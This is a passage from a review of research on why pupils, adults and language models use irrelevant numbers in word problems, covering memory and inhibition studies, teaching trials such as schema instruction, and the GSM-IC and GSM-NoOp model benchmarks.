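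The researchers used negative priming, a method based on the finding that people who have just suppressed a strategy are slower to use it when the next problem calls for it. By this measure, both children and adults had to suppress the rule. Suppression may therefore be part of how people avoid direct translation, and a pupil could take this shortcut because the habit is strong, because their ability to suppress it is weak, or for both reasons.

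The main evidence about irrelevant facts comes from *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information* (Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto, 1999). The researchers screened 300 Italian fourth-graders and picked 15 poor problem solvers and 18 good ones with similar vocabulary scores and social backgrounds. They gave these children a series of memory tests over two school years.

In one test, the children listened to sets of sentences, said whether each was true, and then had to recall only the last word of each. In another, they heard 12 ordinary word problems and had to recall the relevant information. In one problem, four good friends each buy a pizza and a drink at a pizzeria. The prices were relevant, but the friendship and the pizzeria were not. Several months later, the children read new problems and underlined the parts they needed.

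| Average result | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Last words recalled, out of 18 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Other words recalled by mistake | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Relevant details recalled from the problems | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled from the problems | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Share of relevant parts underlined | 95% | 99% |
| Share of irrelevant parts underlined | 31% | 21% |

The two groups recalled almost the same total number of words from the sentences, about 14 each, but the poor solvers recalled more of the wrong ones. They did as well as the good solvers at repeating lists of words, which suggests that they could store as much but had less control over what they stored. This may not hold for numbers, however. *Working memory and cognitive abilities in children with specific difficulties* (Cornoldi, 2000) reports that poor solvers were worse at retaining numerical information,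 though not words.

Passolunghi and colleagues concluded that the poor solvers could identify irrelevant details, as the underlining results seem to show, but had trouble putting them out of mind. This is plausible, but the poor solvers did underline more irrelevant material, and a real difference of this size could easily go undetected in a study of about 30 children. The researchers acknowledge that this tendency may have contributed to the difference in recall.

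The results are also hard to apply to surplus numbers, because all the numbers in the pizza problem are relevant. The irrelevant details are words, a kind of information that did no harm in Ng's studies. Remembering the pizzeria doesn't put a wrong number into the sum. The children also heard each problem only once before recalling it, whereas pupils usually have the text in front of them.

Comparing good and poor solvers can't establish cause and effect. Weak inhibition might make children bad at word problems, but poor understanding could also make them bad at selecting what to remember. A child who doesn't understand how a problem works has no reason to remember the price of a pizza better than the place where the friends ate it. Poor understanding wouldn't explain the mistakes with unrelated sentences, though, where the rule was to recall the last word. Passolunghi and colleagues say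 they can't tell whether weak inhibition is the basic problem or a result of something more general, such as limited attention.

Larger studies give less support to the idea that memory determines who falls for irrelevant information. Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016), in *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, tested 701 second-graders in the autumn and gave them word problems in the spring. Working memory predicted scores on problems both with and without irrelevant information, as did language ability and the children's earlier skill in arithmetic and word problems. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find patterns and rules without relying on language, was the only measure that predicted scores on problems with irrelevant information but not on those without it.

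This suggests that working out how a problem fits together matters more than blocking out irrelevant information. The evidence is only suggestive, because a predictor can reach statistical significance for one type of problem and just miss it for another without any real difference between them. Hickendorff expected a similar pattern in the Netherlands, but she highlights other differences. Nonverbal reasoning mattered more for one-step word problems than for the same sums without a story, and reading comprehension mattered more for two-step problems than for one-step ones.

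In Nguyen's dissertation on geometry word problems, people with better working memory scored higher overall, but irrelevant information lowered scores by an amount that did not depend on working memory. This is evidence against limited memory as the main cause, since people with less of it should then lose more. Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, studied 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of mathematics difficulties. The position of the irrelevant information and the children's language comprehension both affected their success, but there were no significant interactions between the factors.

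Ng measured inhibition directly, testing both the ability to hold back an automatic response and the ability to resist interference from earlier information. Neither ability was related to problem solving in any of the three studies. But pupils who were better at picking out the irrelevant items in a problem were also better at solving problems. Ng concluded that this skill deserves more attention, along with working memory and calculation. Perhaps pupils who recognise that the pens don't matter aren't tempted to add them, so they have nothing to inhibit.

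This seems to contradict the Italian study, in which poor and good solvers were about equally able to mark what was relevant. But that task may have been too easy to reveal differences, since nearly all the children found the relevant parts. Ng's result also has a weakness, because recognising irrelevant items is so close to understanding the problem that the two scores would probably rise together even if neither ability helped the other.

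Some researchers still defend inhibition as an explanation. Jaffe (2024), in *Inhibition Is Key*, argues from a study of 105 undergraduates that people fail on misleading problems when they don't suppress their usual associations between words and operations. Lee and Lee (2019), in *Inhibition and mathematical performance*, accept that the links found so far between the two are weak and inconsistent, but suggest this may be partly because some tests are too insensitive and some mathematics tasks don't require much inhibition.

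In a later study, *Visual distraction, inhibitory control, and children's math performance*, Lee, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) gave 321 third-graders in Hong Kong arithmetic estimation and inhibition tasks that both involved distraction. Distraction clearly affected performance on both. Some of the children's response times were also related across the tasks, but further analysis suggested this came from general factors such as engagement, not from differences in inhibition. Distraction can evidently harm a whole class's performance without harming the children with the weakest inhibition most.

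### Do some irrelevant numbers interfere by themselves?

If irrelevant numbers cause errors by lingering in memory, small changes that make a number more prominent should cause more errors. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock reported such an effect in adults in 2010. In one of their problems, an architect called Alexis picks up 16 sketches and takes the lift up 7 floors, each 9 feet high, and the solver has to work out how many feet she travels. The answer is 63, but 16 is the sum of 7 and 9, so it might compete with the correct answer in the solver's memory. People made more errors when the irrelevant number was this kind of sum and the main character was holding the objects than when, for instance, she had put them down.

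The two experiments had only 38 and 21 participants. In 2019, Jarosz and Jaeger failed to reproduce the result for multiplication, although they did find more errors on division problems when the character put something down. *When Does the Story Matter?* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger studies, with 205 and 359 students, that found neither effect. For the combination that had mattered in the original experiments, the data from each study were at least seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

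The students answered about 89% of the questions about the story correctly, so they had not skipped the irrelevant sentences. They also rarely confused the operations in the way the theory requires. Of the 1,463 errors that the researchers could classify, only 18 involved adding the numbers instead of multiplying or dividing. Replacing the irrelevant number with the word "some" reduced the error rate on multiplication problems only from 5.4% to 4.6%, and a further analysis suggested that this difference might be due to chance.

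These results are evidence against the idea that merely having an irrelevant number in memory does much harm to a competent adult's performance. They fit with the cycling race and its 10 countries, because sketches, floors and feet are also different sorts of things. But to remove participants who weren't trying, the researchers excluded everyone who got fewer than half the problems right, 40 people in the first study and 64 in the second. This may also have removed some who were easily distracted. The findings are therefore weak evidence about poor solvers, or about children still learning multiplication.

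### Which explanation fits which learners?

For most primary pupils, learned expectations and direct translation (calculating straight from the numbers and keywords) together explain more of this habit than trouble suppressing irrelevant information does. The first two are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. When textbooks contain only useful numbers and reliable keywords, pupils who calculate without picturing the situation still get the right answers, so they have no reason to change their approach.

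Asking pupils afterwards what they think of the question can help show whether they were knowingly playing by the rules or had not noticed a problem. Pupils who are knowingly playing by the rules should find the captain problem odd but answer anyway. In Grenoble, few of the younger pupils did this, and most gave an age without expressing doubt. Some may have kept their doubts to themselves, but the pattern suggests that most young children who answered had not noticed a problem. A larger share of the older pupils who gave an age expressed doubt, so knowingly playing by the rules may explain more of the remaining errors.

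Direct translation is also the best explanation for why some adults add the prices of things Joey didn't buy. Habits from school may have contributed, but these adults were not answering to a teacher.

Pupils who have poor reading comprehension, or who are learning in a second language, may use direct translation because they can't build a situation model from the text, not because they choose to skip it. Hardy's results for second-language learners and Wang's for language comprehension fit this explanation, although neither study shows it directly. Reminding these pupils to "think about the story" would do little if they can't follow it.

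Trouble suppressing irrelevant information best fits a narrower group, children like the 15 in Italy, who have normal vocabulary but persistent difficulty with word problems. It probably contributes to other pupils' errors too, since resisting a misleading keyword takes some inhibition. But it has the weakest support as an explanation of why pupils in general add the pens to the crayons.

The evidence for causes is also uneven. When researchers add a number to a problem and scores fall, the number caused the fall. The findings about working memory, reasoning, reading and the ability to spot irrelevant items are correlational, because they come from comparing children who already differ in these abilities and probably in many other ways. To find out whether spotting irrelevant numbers makes pupils better solvers, researchers would have to teach pupils to spot them and see whether their answers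 improve.

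## Which teaching gets learners to leave irrelevant numbers out?

Researchers have tried to break the habit of using every number with methods ranging from a minute spent warning the class that some problems are odd to several months spent teaching pupils to recognise the structure of each problem. They have usually measured how well pupils solve word problems in general, and have seldom counted how often pupils still use a number they should leave out. The evidence is therefore much better on what raises word-problem scores than on what gets pupils to leave irrelevant numbers out.

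### Warnings, pictures and answer sentences

Most experiments with quick remedies have used problematic problems, like the one about sawing planks. *When a half and a half are not a whole* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) describes a Flemish study from 1994 that later researchers often adapted. Fifth-graders solved 84% of the standard problems but gave realistic answers to only 17% of the problematic ones. They did much better on a problem about a grandfather sharing 18 balloons among 4 grandchildren, where 59% recognised that a child can't have half a balloon. Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure, who ran the study, thought this might be because Flemish pupils learn to write their answers as full sentences, and a sentence about four and a half balloons looks odd.

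Fitzpatrick tested this idea with sixth-graders in Newfoundland. Writing a sentence helped only the boys, and only on division problems that leave a remainder. With 82 pupils and several comparisons, a benefit this narrow could easily be due to chance. Showing pupils examples made realistic answers less common in a second experiment with 139 pupils, and a richer story made no difference in a third with 110.

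Warnings and pictures have done little better. *Making Sense of Word Problems*, by Verschaffel, Greer and De Corte, reviews early attempts in which telling pupils that some problems might be unclear or impossible had, at best, a small effect. Pictures can help only pupils who study them, and Dewolf and colleagues found in 2015 that pupils give illustrations only superficial attention.

Having pupils act on their answer seemed to make a large difference. DeFranco and Curcio (1997) asked 20 sixth-graders how many 40-seat buses 328 senior citizens would need. Eighteen got it wrong, 12 of them because they misinterpreted the remainder. A month later, the same pupils had to telephone a company and order minivans, each holding 5 children, for a party of 32. This time 16 got it right. The second division is easier, and the pupils had already met a similar problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate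 the effect of the telephone call. But a pupil placing an order has a reason to check an answer of 6.4, because the number of minivans must be whole.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to surplus numbers. A warning might work better for the crayon problem, because everything a pupil needs is in the text and a pupil who rereads it can find the pens. The adults who got the chips problem right often said they had suspected a trick, but Lawson and colleagues had not warned them of one. Warning half of a class about extra numbers would be an easy way to test whether a warning helps. Even if it does, pupils would also have to learn to check without one.

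### Underlining the question and crossing out the rest

Marking routines are meant to make checking for irrelevant numbers a habit. Swanson (2015) taught a six-step routine in *Cognitive strategy interventions improve word problem solving and working memory in children*. Pupils underline the question, circle the numbers, put a square around the key word, cross out information they don't need, decide whether to add or subtract, and solve the problem.

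On the crayon problem, a pupil following these steps would circle 12, 3 and 9 before reaching the crossing-out step. That step works only if the pupil notices that the question isn't about pens, and the routine includes no way to check this. The key-word step may do harm, because keywords are so unreliable on multi-step problems.

Swanson randomly assigned 204 third-graders in southern California to ordinary lessons or to one of three kinds of small-group teaching. One group learned the marking routine. Another learned to put the numbers into diagrams that showed either parts making up a whole or two amounts to compare. The third learned both. The small-group teaching consisted of 20 half-hour lessons over eight weeks. Just under half of the children were weak at word problems, with scores in the bottom quarter on standardised tests.

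All three taught groups also practised with irrelevant sentences. Each practice problem contained one in lessons 1 to 7, two in lessons 8 and 9, three in lessons 10 to 15, four in lessons 16 and 17, and five in lessons 18 to 20. By the end, the children were reading eight-sentence problems.

Afterwards the children took a standardised test of story problems. The table gives their average scores, adjusted for their earlier scores and their reading. Zero is the average score before the lessons, and the unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the children's scores varied at that time.

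| Children | Marking | Diagrams | Both | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solvers, lower working memory | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Weak solvers, higher working memory | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Other pupils, lower working memory | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Other pupils, higher working memory | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Of the three taught groups, only the marking group clearly moved ahead of the children in ordinary lessons, which suggests that practice with irrelevant sentences is not enough to raise scores on this test. The children who learned both methods had the same sentences to ignore and the same crossing-out step, but on average they scored about the same as the children in ordinary lessons.

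Among the weak solvers, those with higher working memory gained from either marking or diagrams, but those with lower working memory showed no significant gain from any strategy. Swanson had seen a similar pattern in earlier studies and suggested that some strategies overtax children who can hold less in mind. A child who has to remember six steps and a diagram has less attention left for the problem.

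That would also explain why the combined method did so badly with the other pupils who had lower working memory, but not why these pupils did best of all in ordinary lessons. The groups behind each figure were small. For example, only 32 weak solvers had higher working memory, or about eight per kind of teaching. The exact order of the methods may therefore be different in a larger study.

Swanson also hoped that practice in ignoring more and more irrelevant sentences would improve working memory. On a test of remembering dots in a grid, all three taught groups scored higher on average than the untaught children. But on a test of remembering words while doing sums, only the diagram group did. All three groups had practised with the same number of irrelevant sentences, so that practice can't explain why only the diagram group did better on the second test.

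An earlier trial came closer to isolating what pupils gain from learning to identify irrelevant sentences. Swanson, Moran and colleagues (2014) gave third-graders at risk of mathematics difficulties 20 lessons over ten weeks. *WWC review of this study* (2020), by the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, reports that one group restated only the question in their own words, while another also restated the relevant and irrelevant sentences. The review found no clear difference in word-problem scores between the two groups, which had 42 pupils combined.

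In a comparison of 45 pupils, the children who restated everything did not do significantly better than children in ordinary lessons either. According to the What Works Clearinghouse, every taught group had practised with irrelevant sentences, rising from none in the first five lessons to four in the last five. Comparisons between groups of about 20 can reliably detect only large differences, so this one could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, neither trial gives much reason to think that labelling sentences as irrelevant is very effective by itself.

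### How schema instruction handles an extra number

Schema instruction starts from the structure of the problem instead of its numbers. Hardy, Powell and Saglam-Ak (2026), in *Implementing Schema Instruction to Support Young Children With Word Problems*, describe three structures, or schemas, that young children usually learn:

- **Total:** parts combine into a whole. A family has 3 dogs and 2 cats, so it has 5 pets. The equation is P1 + P2 = T, for part 1, part 2 and total.
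- **Change:** a starting amount goes up or down. A shelf holds 13 books, a librarian takes 3, and 10 remain. The equation is ST ± C = E, for start, change and end.
- **Difference:** a larger amount exceeds a smaller one. One set of cubbies (small lockers) is 14 inches tall and another is 12, so the first is 2 inches taller. The equation is B – s = D, for bigger, smaller and difference.

One of their examples contains an extra number. Maelia is taking three classes. She has 17 pages to read for a class and has read 13 so far. How many more pages does she need to read? A pupil who relies on the word "more" might add 17 and 13. In four of the trials in the review, Lynn Fuchs of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues taught a routine called RUN (read, underline, name) for such problems. Applied to Maelia's reading, it could go like this:

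1. Read the problem.
2. Underline what it is mostly about, which is pages.
3. Name the problem type. The 17 pages consist of the pages Maelia has read and the pages she hasn't, so this is a Total problem.
4. Write the equation for that type, P1 + P2 = T.
5. Replace the letters with information from the problem. Maelia has read 13 pages, the total is 17 and the other part is unknown, which gives 13 + ? = 17.
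6. Solve the equation. She has 4 pages left.

The 3 doesn't fit this equation because it counts classes, while both parts and the total count pages. A pupil using a marking routine collects all the numbers and then decides which to discard, whereas one using a schema first decides what to look for and then finds the numbers that fit, so there may be no irrelevant numbers to suppress.

The crayon problem is a harder test of this method. It is also a Total problem, and Total problems can have more than two parts, so a pupil could correctly name the type and still write 12 + 3 + 9 = 24. To leave out the pens, the pupil has to label the total as "crayons" and check each part against that label. Schemas should therefore work best on numbers like Maelia's three classes, which measure something different from the rest, but pupils already seem least tempted to use such numbers.

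Some teachers begin with numberless stories, such as one in which Maelia has some pages to read and has read some of them. Pupils can't calculate anything, so they have to discuss what is happening. Six of the 13 studies that Hardy and colleagues reviewed used either numberless stories or complete stories with nothing left to find.

All 13 studies also used diagrams. A schema diagram contains only spaces for the quantities and the relation between them, unlike a picture of Maelia with her books. The kind of diagram seems to matter. *Problem-appropriate diagram instruction for improving mathematical word problem solving* reports that students solved more problems correctly, and found them less taxing, after learning to draw diagrams suited to particular problem types. It concludes that general advice to draw a diagram may not be enough.

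### What the trials of schema instruction found

Fuchs and her colleagues have run several of the main trials. In the first, Fuchs, Seethaler and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 35 third-graders with difficulties in both mathematics and reading to ordinary lessons alone or ordinary lessons plus tutoring three times a week for 12 weeks. Tutors taught the three schemas and then how to apply them to problems that look unfamiliar because, for instance, they include irrelevant information, use larger numbers or have the unknown at the start. Fuchs and colleagues call this "schema-broadening" because pupils learn that a problem can look different and still have the same structure.

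A trial of schema tutoring, which taught pupils to sort word problems by type, reported large effects on a wide range of word problems. But the trial was very small. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, counts only 25 pupils in the analysis. The comparison is still informative in one respect, because classroom teachers were also explicitly teaching the same three problem types, but without showing pupils how to sort them. However, only the tutored pupils received individual attention, so the benefits might not have come from the schemas alone.

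The next table shows the results of four later trials, taken from the review by Hardy and colleagues. Each effect is the difference in average score between pupils who received the teaching being tested and pupils in ordinary lessons, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.46 means that the average pupil who received the teaching did better than about 68% of the comparison group. The tests in the first effect column closely matched the teaching. Those in the second covered a wider range of mathematics, and the effects on them were not statistically significant.

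| Trial | Pupils | Format | Closely matched test | Broader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Zumeta and colleagues (2010) | 270 second-graders | Whole class | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Fuchs, Powell and colleagues (2014) | 1,102 second-graders | Whole class and small groups | 0.86 | 0.15 and 0.05 |
| Fuchs, Seethaler and colleagues (2021) | 391 first-graders at risk of mathematics difficulties | One-to-one | 1.08, or 1.75 with language lessons | None listed |
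| Fuchs, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) | 240 second-graders with mathematics difficulties | One-to-one | 1.51, or 1.36 with memory training | None listed |

The 2010 trial lasted 16 weeks, and the researchers assigned 18 teachers at random to schema instruction or conventional lessons. In the 2021 and 2022 trials, each tutored pupil received 22.5 hours of teaching.

The last two trials also give evidence about why pupils make mistakes. In the 2021 trial, one group spent part of the tutoring on the language of word problems, including comparison words such as "fewer", linking words such as "because", and category words such as "pets" for cats and dogs. This group did considerably better than the other tutored group, which had the same total teaching time. Its pupils started 1.54 standard deviations behind classmates who were not at risk and finished 0.51 ahead of them on the test. This supports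 the idea that some children calculate straight from the numbers because they can't follow the text.

Working-memory training did not produce a similar benefit. In a 2022 study, pupils who spent some of their tutoring on mathematical memory exercises did slightly worse than those who spent more of it on schemas, though both groups did much better than the comparison group. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the extra schema teaching explains the difference. Weak memory could still be a cause of mistakes, since the exercises may not have improved memory enough to reduce them.

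The large effects from one-to-one tutoring probably overstate the benefit of schemas, because the comparison pupils had no tutor. In a fairer comparison by Jitendra, Dupuis and colleagues (2013), 109 third-graders all received extra mathematics teaching in groups of two to four for 12 weeks, but only some learned schemas. The schema group scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on word problems. What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Schema-Based Instruction* (2020) gives this trial its top rating, because assignment was random and few pupils dropped out.

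Hardy and colleagues conclude that schema instruction helps children in Grades 1 and 2. Their 13 studies involved about 2,100 children, but seven followed only a few children each, and researchers did most of the teaching. In one of the few studies where a school's own teacher taught the lessons, two of the four pupils with full results improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. The researchers blamed off-task behaviour, weak calculation skills and too little teaching time. In another small study, all four pupils learned to draw more accurate diagrams, but only two clearly got better at solving the problems.

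The Council for Exceptional Children (2025), an American professional association for special education, reports successful use with older pupils, up to middle school, including with more complex mathematics.

### Do the gains reach unfamiliar problems?

The broader tests in the 2010 and 2014 trials suggest that young children apply little of what they learn to problems unlike those they studied. The 0.27 in the first trial might be a real but modest gain that 18 classrooms were too few to confirm. The 0.05 in the much larger second trial is close to zero. Fuchs and colleagues point out that the broader tests were multiple-choice and included multiplication, division and fractions, which the lessons hadn't covered.

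This is a reasonable defence of the lessons, since nobody would expect a child who has studied addition schemas to divide fractions. But it also shows a limit of schema instruction. A pupil who knows three structures can check whether a number fits one of those three. If a problem has a different structure, the pupil has no equation for working out which numbers belong and may go back to using all of them.

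An earlier analysis of 21 studies (Peltier and Vannest, 2017) found more favourable results, with average effects of 1.57 on tests similar to the lessons and 1.09 on more distant ones. Only two of the studies involved children below Grade 3, and older pupils may transfer what they learn more easily. Results also varied widely between studies, and a "distant" test in one study may have been much more similar to the lessons than a national achievement test would be.

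None of these results shows whether pupils can ignore a new kind of irrelevant number. Five of the 13 studies in the 2026 review included at least one feature that Hardy and colleagues classify as changing how a problem looks, such as irrelevant information, charts or combined schemas. Their list of these features comes from the 2010 trial, so pupils in that trial probably practised with irrelevant information, as the tutored pupils in the 2008 trial did. The review does not mention irrelevant information when describing the 2010 and 2021 tests, and it gives no separate scores for problems that contain it.

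The review mentions an irrelevant number in the test for only one study, in which Rockwell (2012) taught a first-grader with autism. Some problems in a follow-up test contained an extra number, and the child reached top scores. However, on the Difference problems, he never scored higher after the lessons than his best score before them. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to better handling of extra numbers, because the test also varied the position of the unknown.

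### Changing what the class expects

A child who has learned a schema such as P1 + P2 = T may still believe that every mathematics problem has an answer and that a good pupil always finds it. In *Teaching Realistic Mathematical Modeling in the Elementary School*, Verschaffel and De Corte (1997) describe an experiment in which they tried to change these beliefs in one class of 10- and 11-year-olds, with two other classes for comparison.

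In the experimental class, pupils treated each word problem as a situation to model. They discussed in groups, and then as a class, what a solution assumed and whether the calculation suited the situation. Objections about leftover pieces of plank, which a teacher might treat as disruptive in an ordinary lesson, became part of the work. Afterwards, this class gave more realistic answers than the comparison classes, including on problems that differed from those in the lessons.

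This result is more encouraging than those for warnings and answer sentences, and it fits the view that pupils ignore reality partly because school rewards them for it. But with only one experimental class, the teacher or the mix of children could account for some of the difference. The lessons also changed several things at once, including the problems, the group work and what the teacher counted as a good answer.

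The experiment was about realistic thinking, which is only part of what pupils need to ignore a surplus number. A pupil who learns to ask what a calculation means should be less likely to add pens to crayons. But having 24 objects in two boxes is realistic, so checking whether the answer is plausible won't reveal the mistake, and the pupil has to check it against the question.

### What does practice with distractors add?

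Practice on problems with irrelevant numbers may well help pupils learn that not every number matters. These trials don't show how much it helps, because the programmes that included it also taught pupils to identify the question, use diagrams or name the problem type. Some of the later Fuchs programmes added flash cards, hand gestures, and prizes for staying on task.

Swanson's two trials come closest to separating these parts, but all the taught groups practised with irrelevant sentences. The trials can therefore show whether a particular strategy adds something to that practice, but not how much the practice helps when a strategy is also taught. The tests were also too general to reveal much about distraction, because most of their problems had no extra numbers. A child could become far better at ignoring such numbers and still gain little on the test.

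It is also unclear whether the irrelevant sentences in the practice problems contained numbers. Swanson divides each problem into question sentences, number sentences and irrelevant sentences, which suggests that many of the irrelevant ones had no numbers. If so, the children may have been learning to ignore sentences that cause little trouble, since Ng found that extra numbers did harm but extra words did not.

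The size of the effects suggests that schema instruction mostly helps in ways other than teaching pupils to leave numbers out. Hickendorff found that an extra number lowered scores in the Netherlands by less than 4 percentage points, so a lesson that eliminated distraction would have raised those pupils' scores by only that much. Effects of a standard deviation, on tests made up largely of ordinary problems, must come mainly from pupils getting better at choosing the right operation and setting up the equation. Pupils like those in Spain, about a third of whom added the pens, have more to gain from learning to leave numbers out.

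A direct test would give two groups the same schema lessons, one with ordinary problems and the other with extra numbers in some of the problems. Both groups would then solve new problems with and without extra numbers, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers used an extra number. Some of the extra numbers should count things similar to the relevant ones, such as pens in a problem about crayons, because a pupil who ignores Maelia's three classes may still use the number of pens.

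The test would also need problems in which every number matters. In Swanson's 2015 trial, every problem the children practised alone contained at least one irrelevant sentence. Children could learn from this to always cross something out, which is also an unreliable rule. They would do well on the original crayon problem, but if Lorena's second box held 3 red crayons and 9 blue ones, they might leave out the 3 and answer 21 again.

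## Do language models make the same mistake on word problems?

Language models made this mistake in the first tests for it, and some open models from 2024 still make it often. It is less clear whether the strongest current models do, because nearly all the published scores come from older, weaker models. The irrelevant details also vary a lot between tests, from a stranger's shoe size to a remark that a careful reader might think was meant to affect the answer.

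### One irrelevant sentence

In 2023, Shi and colleagues introduced a test called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They started from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. From 1,000 of these, they chose 100 that a model could already solve with at least one of their prompts, then added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question.

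In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and she already has 5 tickets. The solver must work out how many more she should buy, which is 8. The altered version adds that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

The researchers varied three features of the added sentence. Its topic could be close to the problem, like the ride to the bus station, or far from it, like someone's shoe size. The person it mentioned could be linked to the story, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or a stranger called Ada. Its number could be within a factor of ten of one already in the problem or its solution, or very different in size.

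They tested code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, on 4,000 of the resulting items, using several kinds of prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt includes a solved problem with the steps written out. A least-to-most prompt includes an example of breaking a problem into smaller questions, and a program prompt includes a solution written in Python. A zero-shot prompt has no solved problem, only an instruction to think step by step. The researchers also ran each prompt with an extra instruction: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

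| Prompt | Clean problems | Distractor added | Distractor and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Zero-shot | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

The model solved every version of far fewer base problems. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it did so for 6 of the 100, or 15 with the instruction. With the least-to-most prompt, it did so for 18, or 25 with the instruction.

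The sample had about 40 versions of each base problem, each with an irrelevant sentence added. The best result came from running the least-to-most prompt 20 times on each version and taking the most common answer. This method solved 93.4% of all versions, and it solved every version of 45% of the base problems. If the errors had fallen at random, only about 7% of base problems would have had none, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems.

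Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped a little. Giving it a solved example that contained a distractor helped about as much (76.8% with chain of thought), and doing both raised the score only to 78.1%. Neither change lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems by more than about two points, so the model had not simply started discarding information from every problem.

An irrelevant sentence could change the model's reasoning even when the model didn't use the number in it. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The correct answer for Maria's yearly spending on soap is $48. With the least-to-most prompt, the model mixed up Maria's soap with the neighbour's 10 months and answered $960. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it counted 12 bars a year instead of six and answered $96, although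 it had solved the problem with that prompt when the neighbour wasn't mentioned.

Shi and colleagues chose problems that the model had already solved, sometimes perhaps by luck, and they did not test a harmless added sentence for comparison. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from changing the text at all.

Other researchers found GSM-IC's distractors too crude. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of whether information about a text's structure helps models solve problems, left GSM-IC out because a remark about a brother's shoe size makes the story awkward. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write distractors that fit the story better. In one problem, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the distractor is that a medium pizza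 has 12 slices.

Llama 2 7B, a small model, got 62.0% of ordinary GSM8K problems right but only 40.2% of the problems with these distractors. It got 56.3% on an older set whose distractors fit the problems less well. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the new distractors and checked them. One of its drafts gave a girl $2 more towards a wallet, which changed the answer. The check caught that mistake, but if it missed any others, a model that solved those problems correctly would be marked wrong.

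### Remarks that seem to matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used even more tempting distractors. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added remarks that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. They called this test GSM-NoOp, from "no operation".

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

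| Model | Without the remark | With the remark | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 83% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 66% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 25% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 22% |

Solved examples helped less than they had on GSM-IC. Eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, improved some weak models' scores a lot but barely changed others'. Eight solved problems that contained their own irrelevant remarks made no difference to Llama 3 8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not really reasoning.

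*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) disputes the paper's other main evidence for this conclusion, a drop in accuracy when the researchers changed only names and numbers. In its re-analysis, the drop was statistically significant for 8 of 20 models, and larger numbers in the new problems partly or fully explained several of the declines. This weakens the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't explain the GSM-NoOp results, because both scores in the table come from problems with changed names and numbers.

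A more relevant objection is that some of the remarks might reasonably seem to matter. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post whose title alludes to Paul Grice, a philosopher of conversation, makes this case for the kiwis. If a friend in a pub asked this question and mentioned that five kiwis were small, the listener would assume the size mattered and might well leave those five out of the count. The blogger thinks people learn to suspect such details in tests through years of schooling. When told that tests can include irrelevant information meant to mislead, ChatGPT answered 190. But this was a single try, with no attempt without the warning for comparison, and the warning nearly gives the answer away.

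The objection is stronger for some items than for others. Answering 185 to the kiwi problem requires assuming that small kiwis don't count, which the problem never says, although the word "but" hints at it. Another item asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both gave $39, the difference for the items left after the donation. Because the question presents the donation as a condition, a solver could easily assume it should affect the answer.

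The objection fails for a third item, in which the task is to calculate what Liam should pay for school supplies now, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. The listed prices are today's, so no sensible reading supports the discount. Ambiguity may therefore excuse some of the errors on GSM-NoOp, but not all of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores from people, so it is unknown how many adults would also subtract the five kiwis.

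### When the problem itself is odd

Strohmaier and colleagues tested models on a broader set of 287 problems. They took 100 at random from GSM8K and 100 from SVAMP, a collection of simpler word problems. Another 48 were typical of research on mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different stories. The last 39 were nearly all classical problematic problems, such as the captain problem.

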